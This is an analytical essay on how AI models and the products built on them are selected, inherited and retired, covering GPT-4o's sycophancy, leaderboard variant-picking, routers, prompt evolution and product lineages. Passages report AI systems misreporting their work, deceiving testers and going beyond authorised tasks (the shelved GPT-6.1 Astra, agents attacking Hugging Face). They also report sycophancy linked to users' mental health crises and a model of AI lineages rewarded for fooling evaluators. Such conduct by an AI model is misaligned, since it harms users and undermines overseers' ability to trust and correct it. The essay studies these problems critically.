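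*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) dates the start of the trouble to March, a month before the April update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders began receiving puzzling emails that month from people who described incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. Restoring the previous version therefore cannot have removed whatever produced those conversations. The withdrawal reversed an increase in sycophancy that almost anyone could notice, but it may have left most of the underlying trait in place.

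The newspaper found nearly fifty cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life. By late August 2025, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, which contains allegations that a court has to test. The cases are evidence that something may have gone badly wrong, but they cannot establish how often. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and some of them would have had a crisis whatever chatbot they used.

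### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o's sycophancy had embarrassed OpenAI, but some customers were attached to the model. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After fierce protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. OpenAI (2026) explained that these subscribers needed time to move their work, such as creative brainstorming, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

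OpenAI writes that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and gave users control over warmth and enthusiasm. Their complaints therefore helped pass on part of GPT-4o's manner through the firm's decisions, whether or not the new models inherited any of its weights. Warmth is different from sycophancy, since a friendly model can still tell someone that they are wrong. But if users' ratings don't separate the two, a developer that trains for one may get some of the other.

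OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates its popularity among those who had the choice. If, for example, one user in twenty had access to GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Users also had to select it in place of a newer model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users who were unwilling to give it up tried to replace it at home.

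Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their custom assistants until 3 April, after which no ChatGPT plan offered it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* still listed it in June 2026 as available to developers through the company's API, so the checkpoint could keep running in other products. Users could still continue their old ChatGPT conversations, but with newer models. GPT-5.1, one of the models that GPT-4o's users had helped to shape, had already left ChatGPT on 11 March.

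### Why an A/B test misses the cost of a scandal

A firm has reasons to reject a trait that its users like. Suppose a chatbot company with yearly revenue of $1 billion is considering a more flattering variant of its model. The variant would add 3% to revenue, or $30 million a year. It might also cause a scandal that costs the company 40% of a year's revenue, or $400 million. If p is the probability of such a scandal within the year, the company should drop the variant when

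p × 40% > 3%, that is, when p > 7.5%.

At a 10% probability of scandal, the expected loss is $40 million against a gain of $30 million. Yet a two-week A/B test would almost certainly favour the variant. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a scandal in any two weeks is about 0.4%, and the chance during the test is even lower because only a small proportion of customers have the variant.

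A longer test would not solve the problem. If a scandal broke during the test, customers with the old version would read the same news and might cancel too. Both groups would shrink, and the comparison would still favour the flattering variant. An A/B test compares variants inside one firm, so it does not measure the damage a scandal does to the whole firm relative to its rivals. The same conflict between levels occurs in Lewontin's mould, where the faster-multiplying particle can kill its host.

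Someone at the firm therefore has to use judgement to account for harm that user approval doesn't measure. The testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was off had the kind of information the company needed, but in a form that other evidence could easily outweigh.

### Whether reputation disciplines the firm

The speed of OpenAI's withdrawal is the best evidence that firms do overrule user approval. The company dropped a version that its own tests had favoured, three days after finishing the release. It may also have accepted lower engagement when it made later corrections. The essay *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes Hill's conclusion that making the chatbot safer led to "less usage".

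But this does not show that customers punished OpenAI for sycophancy. The company's accounts of the episode give no count of cancellations and do not mention lost revenue as a reason for the withdrawal. The customer reactions on record mostly rewarded sycophancy, even though it had damaged the company's reputation. Hill's observation suggests that customers used the product less after it became safer, and the protests of August 2025 came from people who wanted the old model back.

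Growth can also hide cancellations. If a chatbot gains 10% more customers in a month and loses 3% to a scandal, the company still reports 7% growth. Measuring the scandal's effect would require comparing daily cancellations before and after the news with those at rival services over the same days.

Reputation could still influence a firm that fears losing customers, because the firm may correct itself before any of them leave. The data would then show no exodus. Lawsuits, regulators and the firm's own staff can also force a correction without any customer leaving. OpenAI's record does not separate these influences, so the argument that customers in particular disciplined the firm rests mainly on what its managers may have feared.

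Concealment, habit and delay all weaken that fear. Suppose the invented company's flattering variant has a 20% chance each year of doing serious harm. If every such harm became a scandal costing 40% of revenue, the expected loss would be 8%, more than the 3% gain, and the firm should drop the variant. But if the public learns of the harm and blames the company only half the time, and habit keeps enough customers that a scandal costs only 20% of revenue, the expected loss falls to 2%. The firm then profits by keeping the variant, even though it harms users as much as before.

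Sycophancy can stay hidden without a cover-up, because conversations are private and users have no reason to complain when a chatbot persuades them they were right all along. The April update was an exception because millions of people could compare their absurdly flattering replies within days. Sycophancy at a steadier level would have been much harder to notice.

Customers are more likely to stay with a provider out of habit when the alternatives have the same fault. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy widespread across the eleven models they tested, so a customer who left one provider because of it might well have met it again at the next. They doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem and propose that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release.

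The puzzling emails reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, the investigation appeared in November, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. In those eleven months the company released several successors, at least two shaped by the preferences of people who missed the old model. A scandal this late can still cost the firm money, but by then the trait may already have passed into the models customers are using.

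## How developers and users select model checkpoints

Developers select checkpoints before customers do. Researchers abandon some training runs, compare candidates and reject some of the finalists, so customers can choose only among the checkpoints that developers release. Developers can also use a checkpoint to build later models without ever releasing it.

### From training run to retirement

Researchers save checkpoints while they train a base model on a large body of text, and again while they fine-tune it. The usual path looks roughly like this:

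| Stage | Selector | Criterion | What can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Research team | Prediction error and benchmark scores for the computing spent | Base weights, data mixture |
| Candidate | Fine-tuning team | Reward signals, sample answers | Fine-tuned weights, scored answers |
| Internal tests | Safety and product teams | Capability, behaviour, A/B results | New tests and training methods, and the weights even of a rejected model |
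| Release | Management | Test results, running costs, rivals' launches | Copies of the weights, outputs that others can train on |
| Default status | Product teams, app developers | Quality, speed, price | Usage records and feedback |
| Retirement | Management | Remaining demand, cost of upkeep | Data, methods and archived weights |

A new model can also inherit behaviour through distillation, in which a developer trains it on an older model's outputs without copying the older model's weights. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) starts from the observation that most new language models inherit data or initial weights from existing ones.

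Outsiders usually cannot see a closed model's ancestry, so Yax and colleagues inferred it from what the models write. They gave each model the openings of lines from mathematics and coding tests, sampled many continuations and compared the first few characters. Similarity ranges from 0, for two models with no continuation in common, to 1, for two that continue every opening in the same proportions. They used these scores to draw family trees covering 111 open and 45 closed models. The tree's shape matched the known history of five related models from the French developer Mistral. But similar outputs can come from shared weights, shared data or distillation, and the method does not distinguish among these causes.

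Once a developer releases a model, outside organisations and users can also choose whether to use it, and access often widens in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave the model to a limited set of organisations in September 2026 before extending it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. The makers of Devin, a coding agent, tested the model on their own benchmark and began adding it to their product on launch day, choosing a checkpoint on behalf of all their customers.

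When a product team makes a model the default, the model gains traffic from people who never compared it with others, and a router may replace it without their noticing. A developer that retires a checkpoint stops serving it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but can keep the file and train from it again.

### The best of 27 variants

Developers often fine-tune one base model in several ways and keep the variant that scores best. Some have used Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, for this. Visitors to the site see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one, and LMArena converts the votes into a score for each model.

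*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many private variants on Chatbot Arena and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a rival developer, but their affiliation doesn't affect the statistical problem they describe.

Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus an error that depends on which visitors happened to vote. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the true score. The excess is about 0.85 standard errors with three variants and about 1.5 with ten. If the standard error is 10 points, the top scorer of the 27 will on average appear 20 points better than it is. On the Arena's scale, that lead implies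 winning about 53% of votes against a model that is really its equal.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small version of this test. They entered two identical copies of one model, and their scores differed by 17 points.

In practice, variants differ in quality, so testing many of them finds better ones. If their true quality varies as much as the measurement error does, the winner's score will exceed the average by about 2.8 standard errors, half from better quality and half from luck. The developer can reasonably release that variant, but publishing the winning score as an estimate of its quality is a mistake, because a new round of votes would on average remove the half due to luck. If developers publish such scores, customers who choose by rank may favour the developer that ran the most trials.

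In April 2025, Meta advertised the LMArena score of an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, which had reached second place, but published the weights of a different version. The published version placed 32nd when LMArena added it. Other developers therefore could not copy the checkpoint that had earned the high ranking.

LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version had been customised to appeal to human voters, and it tightened its rules. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared, LMArena indicated that it would change how it samples models for comparison, but it rejected the proposal to publish the scores of unreleased variants. The number of lower-scoring variants tested before a score was published could therefore remain private.

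New votes can correct for luck but not for a taste that voters share. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this second problem. In the model, agents generate several variants of themselves, keep the one that an evaluator scores highest, and pass on what they have learned. More variants always speed up adaptation. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. But if the evaluator has the wrong target, more variants only make the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

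Their measure of the damage is the growth a lineage loses by behaving suboptimally. Let p be the probability that a certain action is the successful one in a given generation, and f the proportion of the lineage that takes it. The loss per generation is

p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f)),

which is zero only when f equals p. If p is 0.8 but the evaluator's target is 0.6, the loss settles at about 0.09, or roughly 9% less growth per generation, however many variants the agents test. Lo and Zhao find that selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. For checkpoints, that would mean waiting for customers to notice a fault that the developer's tests had rewarded.

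### A checkpoint its developer rejected

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after its predecessor. On 28 September, it said it had shelved the model because the model had not met the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, summarised in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

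Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. The new model was less prone to what the company calls model laziness, giving up when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. If one round of training increased both persistence and unauthorised action, the latter may have spread as a by-product, much as wrong answers did in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues. Customers who pay for finished tasks would reward the persistence and might not notice the unauthorised actions.

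A release team that relies on a single safety test could rank two checkpoints differently depending on which test it chose. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both results can be right because the two tests posed different situations.

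OpenAI planned to keep the base of the rejected checkpoint, GPT-6.1 Astra, and give it further reinforcement learning (training by reward) for later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays the *Journal*'s report. Later models could therefore descend from that base even though the checkpoint itself had no customers. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol was already on sale by 29 September, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, so the rejection applied to one checkpoint and left the rest of the version line in place.

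GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, with standard prices for developers 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only recently, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI probably reused an existing base, since seven weeks, some of them without training, is a short time to build a frontier model from scratch. It is unclear whether that base was the one from GPT-6.1.

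When a developer retrains a rejected model, the new version may pass the test and still have the fault. Suppose a test catches a fault nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. If half of the developer's candidates have the fault, about 9% of those that pass will have it. If the fault is hard to remove and 90% of the candidates have it, the figure rises to 47%, because there are so few sound candidates to pass. These calculations assume that the candidates have not been trained on the test. Such training could teach a model to avoid the fault only in the situations the test covers, and a larger share of the passing candidates would then have it.

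Customers had no direct part in the rejection, since none of them had used the model. Their demands may still have given OpenAI a reason to accept it, because persistence is valuable, and a reason to reject it, because another incident would harm the company's reputation.

### Family trees of open models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the descendants of published checkpoints on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. They collected records of 1.86 million models and built family trees from tags naming the model each uploader started from. The trees include fine-tuned models, adapters (small sets of added weights), quantized copies (stored with less numerical precision) and merges of several parents.

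Models vary widely in how many derivatives they have, as the family of IBM's Granite 3.1 shows. IBM's base model had 18 direct children, five of them fine-tuned models and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, yet the family reached 147 models over five generations. Some lines of descent elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

The number of models derived from a checkpoint and its number of downloads also measure different kinds of success. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most derived models, while a small model that detects explicit images had the most downloads.

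To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, short structured text that lists details such as licence, languages and task. They counted the terms in each record, gave rarer terms more weight, and compared the weighted counts using cosine similarity. For this analysis, they used only fine-tuning links, so that each model had a single parent. Related models were much more alike than random pairs. Two other measures and a comparison of the models' documentation gave broadly similar results.

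Siblings, however, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each of its two children changes three at random, to new values that rarely coincide. Each child then shares seven traits with the parent but only about five with its sibling, because the changes mostly fall on different traits. If both children instead change the same three traits in the same way, each still shares seven with the parent but all ten with its sibling.

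The changes on Hugging Face were of this second kind. Fine-tuned models tended to drop languages and keep English. Their documentation was about half as long as that of their parent models, and about 30% of derived models had text marked as automatically generated. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases where one model was derived from another, usually to less restrictive terms and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence.

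Some of the resemblance may come from how the records are produced. Many fine-tuners use the same software, which can write the same tags into every record. Siblings also share a tag naming their parent, which the parent lacks, and that tag would raise their similarity if the comparison included it. Laufer and colleagues did not compare weights or behaviour, so two models with nearly identical records could answer a question very differently. They acknowledge that their trees miss every relationship that uploaders did not log.

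They suggest that the shared direction of change reflects pressure from the market or the habits of developers. In the Price equation, however, the drift towards English and looser licences belongs to the second term, the difference between successors and their predecessors. It would occur even if every model had the same number of children, so the drift alone does not show selection. Showing selection would require comparing the number of descendants of otherwise similar models with and without a trait, which the family trees make possible.

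### When models design their successors

On Hugging Face, people both design the variants and choose among them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead models AI systems that design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. In the model, that allocation is the system's fitness.

The possible programs form an endless tree, in which every program has one parent and no lineage returns to an earlier design. In each generation, one multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness, then divides the result among its possible successors according to how likely the program is to design each one. Humans set the fitness values, but the design probabilities follow from the programs themselves.

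In this model, a program's own success matters less than its lineage's. Suppose programs A and B start with equal amounts of computing. A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage has twice as much computing as B's. By the third, B's has 2.25 times its starting amount and is still growing, while A's has stayed at 2 times. Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent. A developer who funds whichever model scores best today could therefore be funding a lineage that soon stops growing.

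Selection does not guarantee improvement. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, fitness falls for as long as the line continues, because humans have nothing better to fund. Biological selection can usually rely on offspring that resemble their parents, but a program that redesigns itself completely may have no offspring that resemble it.

The main theorem supplies the missing heredity through an assumption Harris calls η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and from then on produces only copies of itself. If the fitness of reachable programs also has a finite upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit, and nearly all the computing eventually goes to programs with fitness close to it.

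The proof relies on compound growth. Suppose a locked line with a fitness of 1.5 starts with 1% of the computing, and everything else grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. The locked line has about 47% of the computing after 20 generations and 99% after 40. Better designs may then appear, but each also leaves locked copies, so the population cannot lose its gains.

A weaker assumption, that each program has only probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, gives a much weaker result. The long-run geometric average of fitness is then at least η times the upper limit. If η is 10%, the guaranteed minimum is a tenth of that limit, and average fitness may keep rising and falling indefinitely.

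High fitness is good for people only if humans reward the right traits. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its ability to deceive human evaluators. He assumes that the two evolve independently, so that a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both then rise to their maximum. By the same reasoning, selection favours honesty if evaluators catch deception often enough that it reduces a program's computing on average. But OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra penalised only the deception that its tests had detected.

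Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective performance on tasks instead of human judgement. That would remove the advantage of fooling a human evaluator, though he concedes that programs could still exploit flaws in the tasks. The method is also hard to apply to the qualities that GPT-6.1 Astra lacked, because somebody has to judge what a user authorised and whether the model's report of its work was fair. Convergence cannot protect against a single catastrophic program, which could appear while nearly all the others work well.

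Harris calls the model extremely simplified. It has no communication between AI systems, no alliances or competition between lineages beyond their shares of computing, and no way for a program to change its design strategy in response to what humans do. It also excludes merging and partial reuse, which both already occur among models on Hugging Face. The locking assumption requires a locked copy to keep the same fitness forever, whereas developers change their criteria after an incident and retire old checkpoints when demand falls.

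## Products that outlast the models inside them

OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the day it would stop serving GPT-5 to outside developers. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a product that still requests GPT-5 after that date gets an error, because OpenAI does not redirect the request to a newer model. The product's maker has to switch it to another model, and users may never notice the change.

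The product's maker also chooses the replacement checkpoint. Suppose each request has 1,000 tokens and each answer has 500. At OpenAI's standard prices, a request to GPT-5 mini, which retires on the same day, costs $0.00125. The same request costs $0.0035 on the recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, nearly three times as much, and $0.00035 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. A maker with thin margins might well choose Luna despite OpenAI's recommendation.

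### What a change of model leaves in place

Most of a product lies outside the model's weights, and its parts differ in how well they survive a replacement:

| Part | What it does | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Give the model standing instructions and examples | The text survives, but its wording may suit only the old model |
| Tools | Let the model search files, run code or send messages | The code survives, though the new model may call it differently |
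| Memory | Stores notes and past conversations | The records survive, and the new model may read them differently |
| Retrieval | Finds relevant documents and adds them to a request | The documents survive, as does the search index if a separate model built it |
| Safeguards | Filter content, limit permissions, ask for approval | Outside checks survive, but refusals learned in training leave with the weights |
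| Interface | Shows the work and takes the user's instructions | Survives |
| Router | Decides which model answers | The code survives, but its estimates may no longer fit |

Code that outlasts a model may still need changes to work with its replacement. GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" setting for how much the model reasons before answering, but Terra and Luna do not. Terra can call tools only through one particular OpenAI interface. But TecAdmin expects that changing the model's name will be enough for most code.

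Customised weights are easier to lose than prompts or documents. When OpenAI retires a model, every version that customers have fine-tuned from it stops working on the same day. Suppose two companies taught GPT-5 their house style, one by fine-tuning and the other with a prompt and a library of past documents. When OpenAI retires GPT-5, the first company keeps its training examples but must pay to fine-tune another model on them, while the second can give its prompt and documents to the next model immediately.

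The work of adapting a product to a checkpoint may also keep that checkpoint in use after better ones are available. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that requests for open models in late 2025 still went to Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models had appeared, and to older DeepSeek models alongside their successors. Li and colleagues suggest that developers stay with a version once they have tuned their prompts to it and tested the result, but caution that their figures, a snapshot of one service's traffic, cannot establish this explanation.

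### Harvey and Cursor under successive models

Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, originally ran only on OpenAI's models. In 2025 its staff tested other models on BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) reports that seven models beat Harvey's original system, three of them from laboratories other than OpenAI. Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting, and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis. Harvey added models from Google and Anthropic and now routes tasks among the three suppliers. The original system had lost its technical advantage, but the product continued, now using models from OpenAI's competitors as well.

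Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, has changed more thoroughly. It had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years by August 2026, and it also offered models from other suppliers. Its makers had built a model of their own too, Composer 2, on the open weights of Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Then, within five months, the product got a new owner, a new name and several new models:

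| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Grok 4.5, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI trained alongside Cursor, becomes available on every Cursor plan |
| 14 August | SpaceX completes its $60 billion purchase of Cursor |
| 28 August | OpenAI announces that it will withdraw its models from Cursor |
| 30 November | SpaceX renames the product Grok Build and presents a rewritten interface |
| 2 December | OpenAI and SpaceX agree to keep OpenAI's models in the product, and Grok Build offers the GPT-6 family |

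Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the July launch. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) covers the purchase and the dispute with OpenAI.

Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that even after the rename, the editor kept its agent harness, or scaffold, and users could still choose models from several suppliers. Existing automations kept working, but people who called the assistant from Slack or GitHub had to address it as "@Build".

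The histories of Harvey and Cursor show that a product can survive the replacement of its models. But Harvey changed models because others did better on its tasks, and Cursor changed owners within weeks of changing models, so neither history is a swap test. We can't tell from them how many customers would have left if the models had been worse.

### How a router chooses a model

With a router, a product can change models from one request to the next. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues set out a simple method in *RouteLLM* (2024), which chose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. They trained a small model, largely on votes from Chatbot Arena, to estimate the chance p that the strong model would give the better answer to a request. The router then compared p with a threshold α:

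use the strong model if p ≥ α, and the weak model otherwise.

A request to correct a spelling mistake might have a p of 0.1, and a request to find out why a payment form rejects valid cards might have a p of 0.8. With α at 0.5, the first goes to the weak model and the second to the strong one. Raising α saves money but makes more answers worse. To set α, a product team can run the estimator on past requests and find the value that sends, say, 30% of them to the strong model.

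Current prices show what is at stake. For the same requests of 1,000 tokens and answers of 500, GPT-6.2 Sol costs $0.007 and GPT-6 Luna $0.00035. A million requests cost $7,000 if Sol answers them all. If Sol answers 30% and Luna the rest, they cost

300,000 × $0.007 + 700,000 × $0.00035 = $2,345,

which saves about two thirds, before the small cost of the router itself. Suppose that p averages 20% among the requests sent to Luna. Then 140,000 of the million users' requests get a worse answer than Sol would have given, and the product's maker saves about three cents for each of them. Sol answers under a third of the requests but collects about 90% of the money.

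How much a router saves depends heavily on the requests it receives. Costa cites cost reductions of 85% for RouteLLM on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but only 45% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The router's estimates also reflect the preferences of the people whose votes trained them. If voters prefer flattering answers, the router will tend to send requests to whichever model gives them.

After a developer picks an open model, the service AI Ping chooses which of several competing hosts will handle each request. According to Li and colleagues, who work for the company behind it, the router first discards hosts that do not support the request's format or cannot handle its length. It then looks for the best combination of price, delay, speed and risk of failure, weighted according to the task. They calculate that, compared with buying each model directly from its official service, routing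 lowered the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%.

The calculations cover cost and speed but not whether the answers were equally good. Hosts can compress or alter a model without changing its advertised name, so two hosts advertising the same model may be running different checkpoints. A product can therefore change what its users receive while its name and the model's name stay the same.

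A router itself selects among models, and it can do so millions of times a day. The product's maker decides how much each model's quality counts in those choices. If the maker raises α to save money and no users leave, the cheap checkpoint gains traffic without any customer choosing it.

### Selection among prompts

In 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues simulated an arithmetic market in which every product used the same model, so only the prompts could evolve. Accuracy ended at 94% where agents were fined for errors, at 10% where tokens cost money, and at 67% in the neutral condition, which removed and copied agents at random.

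Each agent started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. In one market, an agent earned 100 units for each answer and was fined 500 for each wrong one, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The first agents were right 37% of the time and lost about 215 units a round on average. In the other market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The first agents used 309 on average and lost about 209 units a round. At these average losses, an agent in either market would last about five rounds.

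The two markets differed more by the end. In the market that fined errors, the average agent was 94% accurate and earned about 70 units a round. In the market that charged for tokens, the average agent used 160 tokens per answer and still lost 60 units a round. Over the whole experiment, the token-charging market replaced about two agents a round, compared with 0.74 in the market that fined errors.

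Family trees of the prompts show the effect of this turnover. All twenty founding prompts were variations on one neutral instruction. In eight of the ten token-charging runs, every agent alive in the last round descended from the same founder. This happened in none of the neutral runs, even though they also replaced two agents a round. On average, the most successful founder accounted for 93% of the final agents in the token-charging market and 32% in the neutral condition. Random replacement alone therefore does not explain why one founder's descendants took over.

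The neutral condition is also a better baseline than the starting point, because the rewriting itself may have favoured more careful working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the altered copies and was told to vary the prompt, but was told nothing about payment. Compared with the neutral condition's final round, the fines raised accuracy by 27 percentage points and the token charge lowered it by 57. The agents that faced fines also wrote longer answers, averaging 443 tokens against 383 in the neutral condition, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

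The experiment shows that selection can drastically change a product's behaviour while the model's weights stay fixed. A test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by itself would have given the same result for both markets, even though one market produced agents that were nearly always right and the other produced agents that were nearly always wrong. No developer had to redesign the prompts for each market.

However, the five-digit arithmetic experiment leaves out much of what happens in a real market. Nobody compared two products, stayed with one out of habit or complained about a wrong answer. The experiment immediately replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of successful prompts, but a company usually cannot read its rival's system prompt. Each market charged for only one thing, while customers usually care about both accuracy and cost.

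The experiment also does not show how the evolved prompts would perform if the model were replaced. "You are a silent calculator" badly hurt the accuracy of a model that needed to write out its working. A later model might get the same sum right without writing anything out, and the same prompt would then save money without reducing accuracy.

### What makes it the same product

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle and the philosopher S. Andrew Inkpen address a similar problem with communities of microbes in *Processes and patterns of interaction as units of selection* (2018). What such a community does is often more stable than the list of species that do it. In the nitrogen cycle, some microbes turn nitrogen gas into ammonia, others turn ammonia into nitrate, and others return the nitrogen to the air. Many unrelated species can perform each step. Doolittle and Inkpen call the process the song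 and the organisms the singers, and argue that selection can act on the song.

A song has no offspring in the ordinary sense but persists by recurring, and some songs recur for longer or in more places than others. A song also helps cause its own recurrence, because each step supplies something that organisms can live on, which favours the evolution of species that can perform the next step. Doolittle and Inkpen therefore think that differential persistence explains the evolution of processes better than differential reproduction does.

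In a coding assistant, the song would be the repeated cycle in which a programmer describes a fault, a model reads the files and proposes a change, the software runs the tests, and the programmer accepts or rejects the result. The models are the singers, which come and go. The cycle also helps produce new models, because a product with paying users gives developers a reason to train models for it. Grok 4.5's developer, for example, trained it alongside Cursor.

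One objection is that too many products share this cycle for it to identify a single lineage. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, go through much the same cycle as Cursor. If a lineage continued wherever the cycle persisted, Cursor could close tomorrow and its lineage would continue in its rivals. A narrower description, such as the exact sequence of Cursor's screens and prompts, avoids this problem, but then almost every update would end a lineage.

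The cycle may also recur because programming requires it. Anyone who repairs software has to read it, change it and check the result, so two teams could arrive at the same cycle without either product inheriting it from the other. A related difficulty is that Earth has only one nitrogen cycle, which therefore has no competitors to outlast, though products do at least form a population.

Descent by copying seems to me the better test of whether a product is the same lineage, and the song explains why new models keep arriving to fit it. By that test, Grok Build descends from Cursor because it inherited Cursor's harness, user settings and connections to other software. SpaceX says it rewrote the main interface from scratch, but the old product contributed even there. ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) reports that a small team used the product's own agents for the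 rewrite and finished in weeks what it had expected to take months.

A product can descend from more than one parent. SpaceX already had its own command-line coding tool. After the merger, Engadget reports, that tool kept its interface but ran Cursor's software for coordinating agents. Whether it counts as a descendant of SpaceX's product or Cursor's depends on whether one traces the interface or the coordinating software. Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Chrome's technology, is a similar case.

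Parts of a product can also pass between competitors. Grok Build's terminal tool can import a user's permissions and other settings from Claude Code, and resume sessions that the user began in Claude Code or Codex. A customer who switches this way keeps much of what made the old tool convenient. The new tool inherits those parts from a competitor and its harness from its own earlier version. Whether something is "the same product" is therefore a matter of degree, most clearly when the copied parts are also the ones that keep customers.

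### When a supplier withdraws its models

A product that can run on any model still needs somebody to supply one. Windsurf, another AI code editor, lost most of its direct access to Claude models in June 2025, when Anthropic cut it off with less than five days' notice, according to Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive. The product's behaviour had not changed, but OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company, and Anthropic was responding to that possible change of owner. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

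OpenAI gave a similar reason for withdrawing from Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, noting that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had violated them by distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI's contract let it cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. It proposed 12 November 2026 as the cutoff, the longest notice the contract provided for, and refused to supply new models in the meantime.

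When several suppliers compete, a product can often replace one that leaves. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, expected little disruption from losing OpenAI's models. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes him as saying that they served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Programmers could also have kept using those models by paying OpenAI directly or by going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

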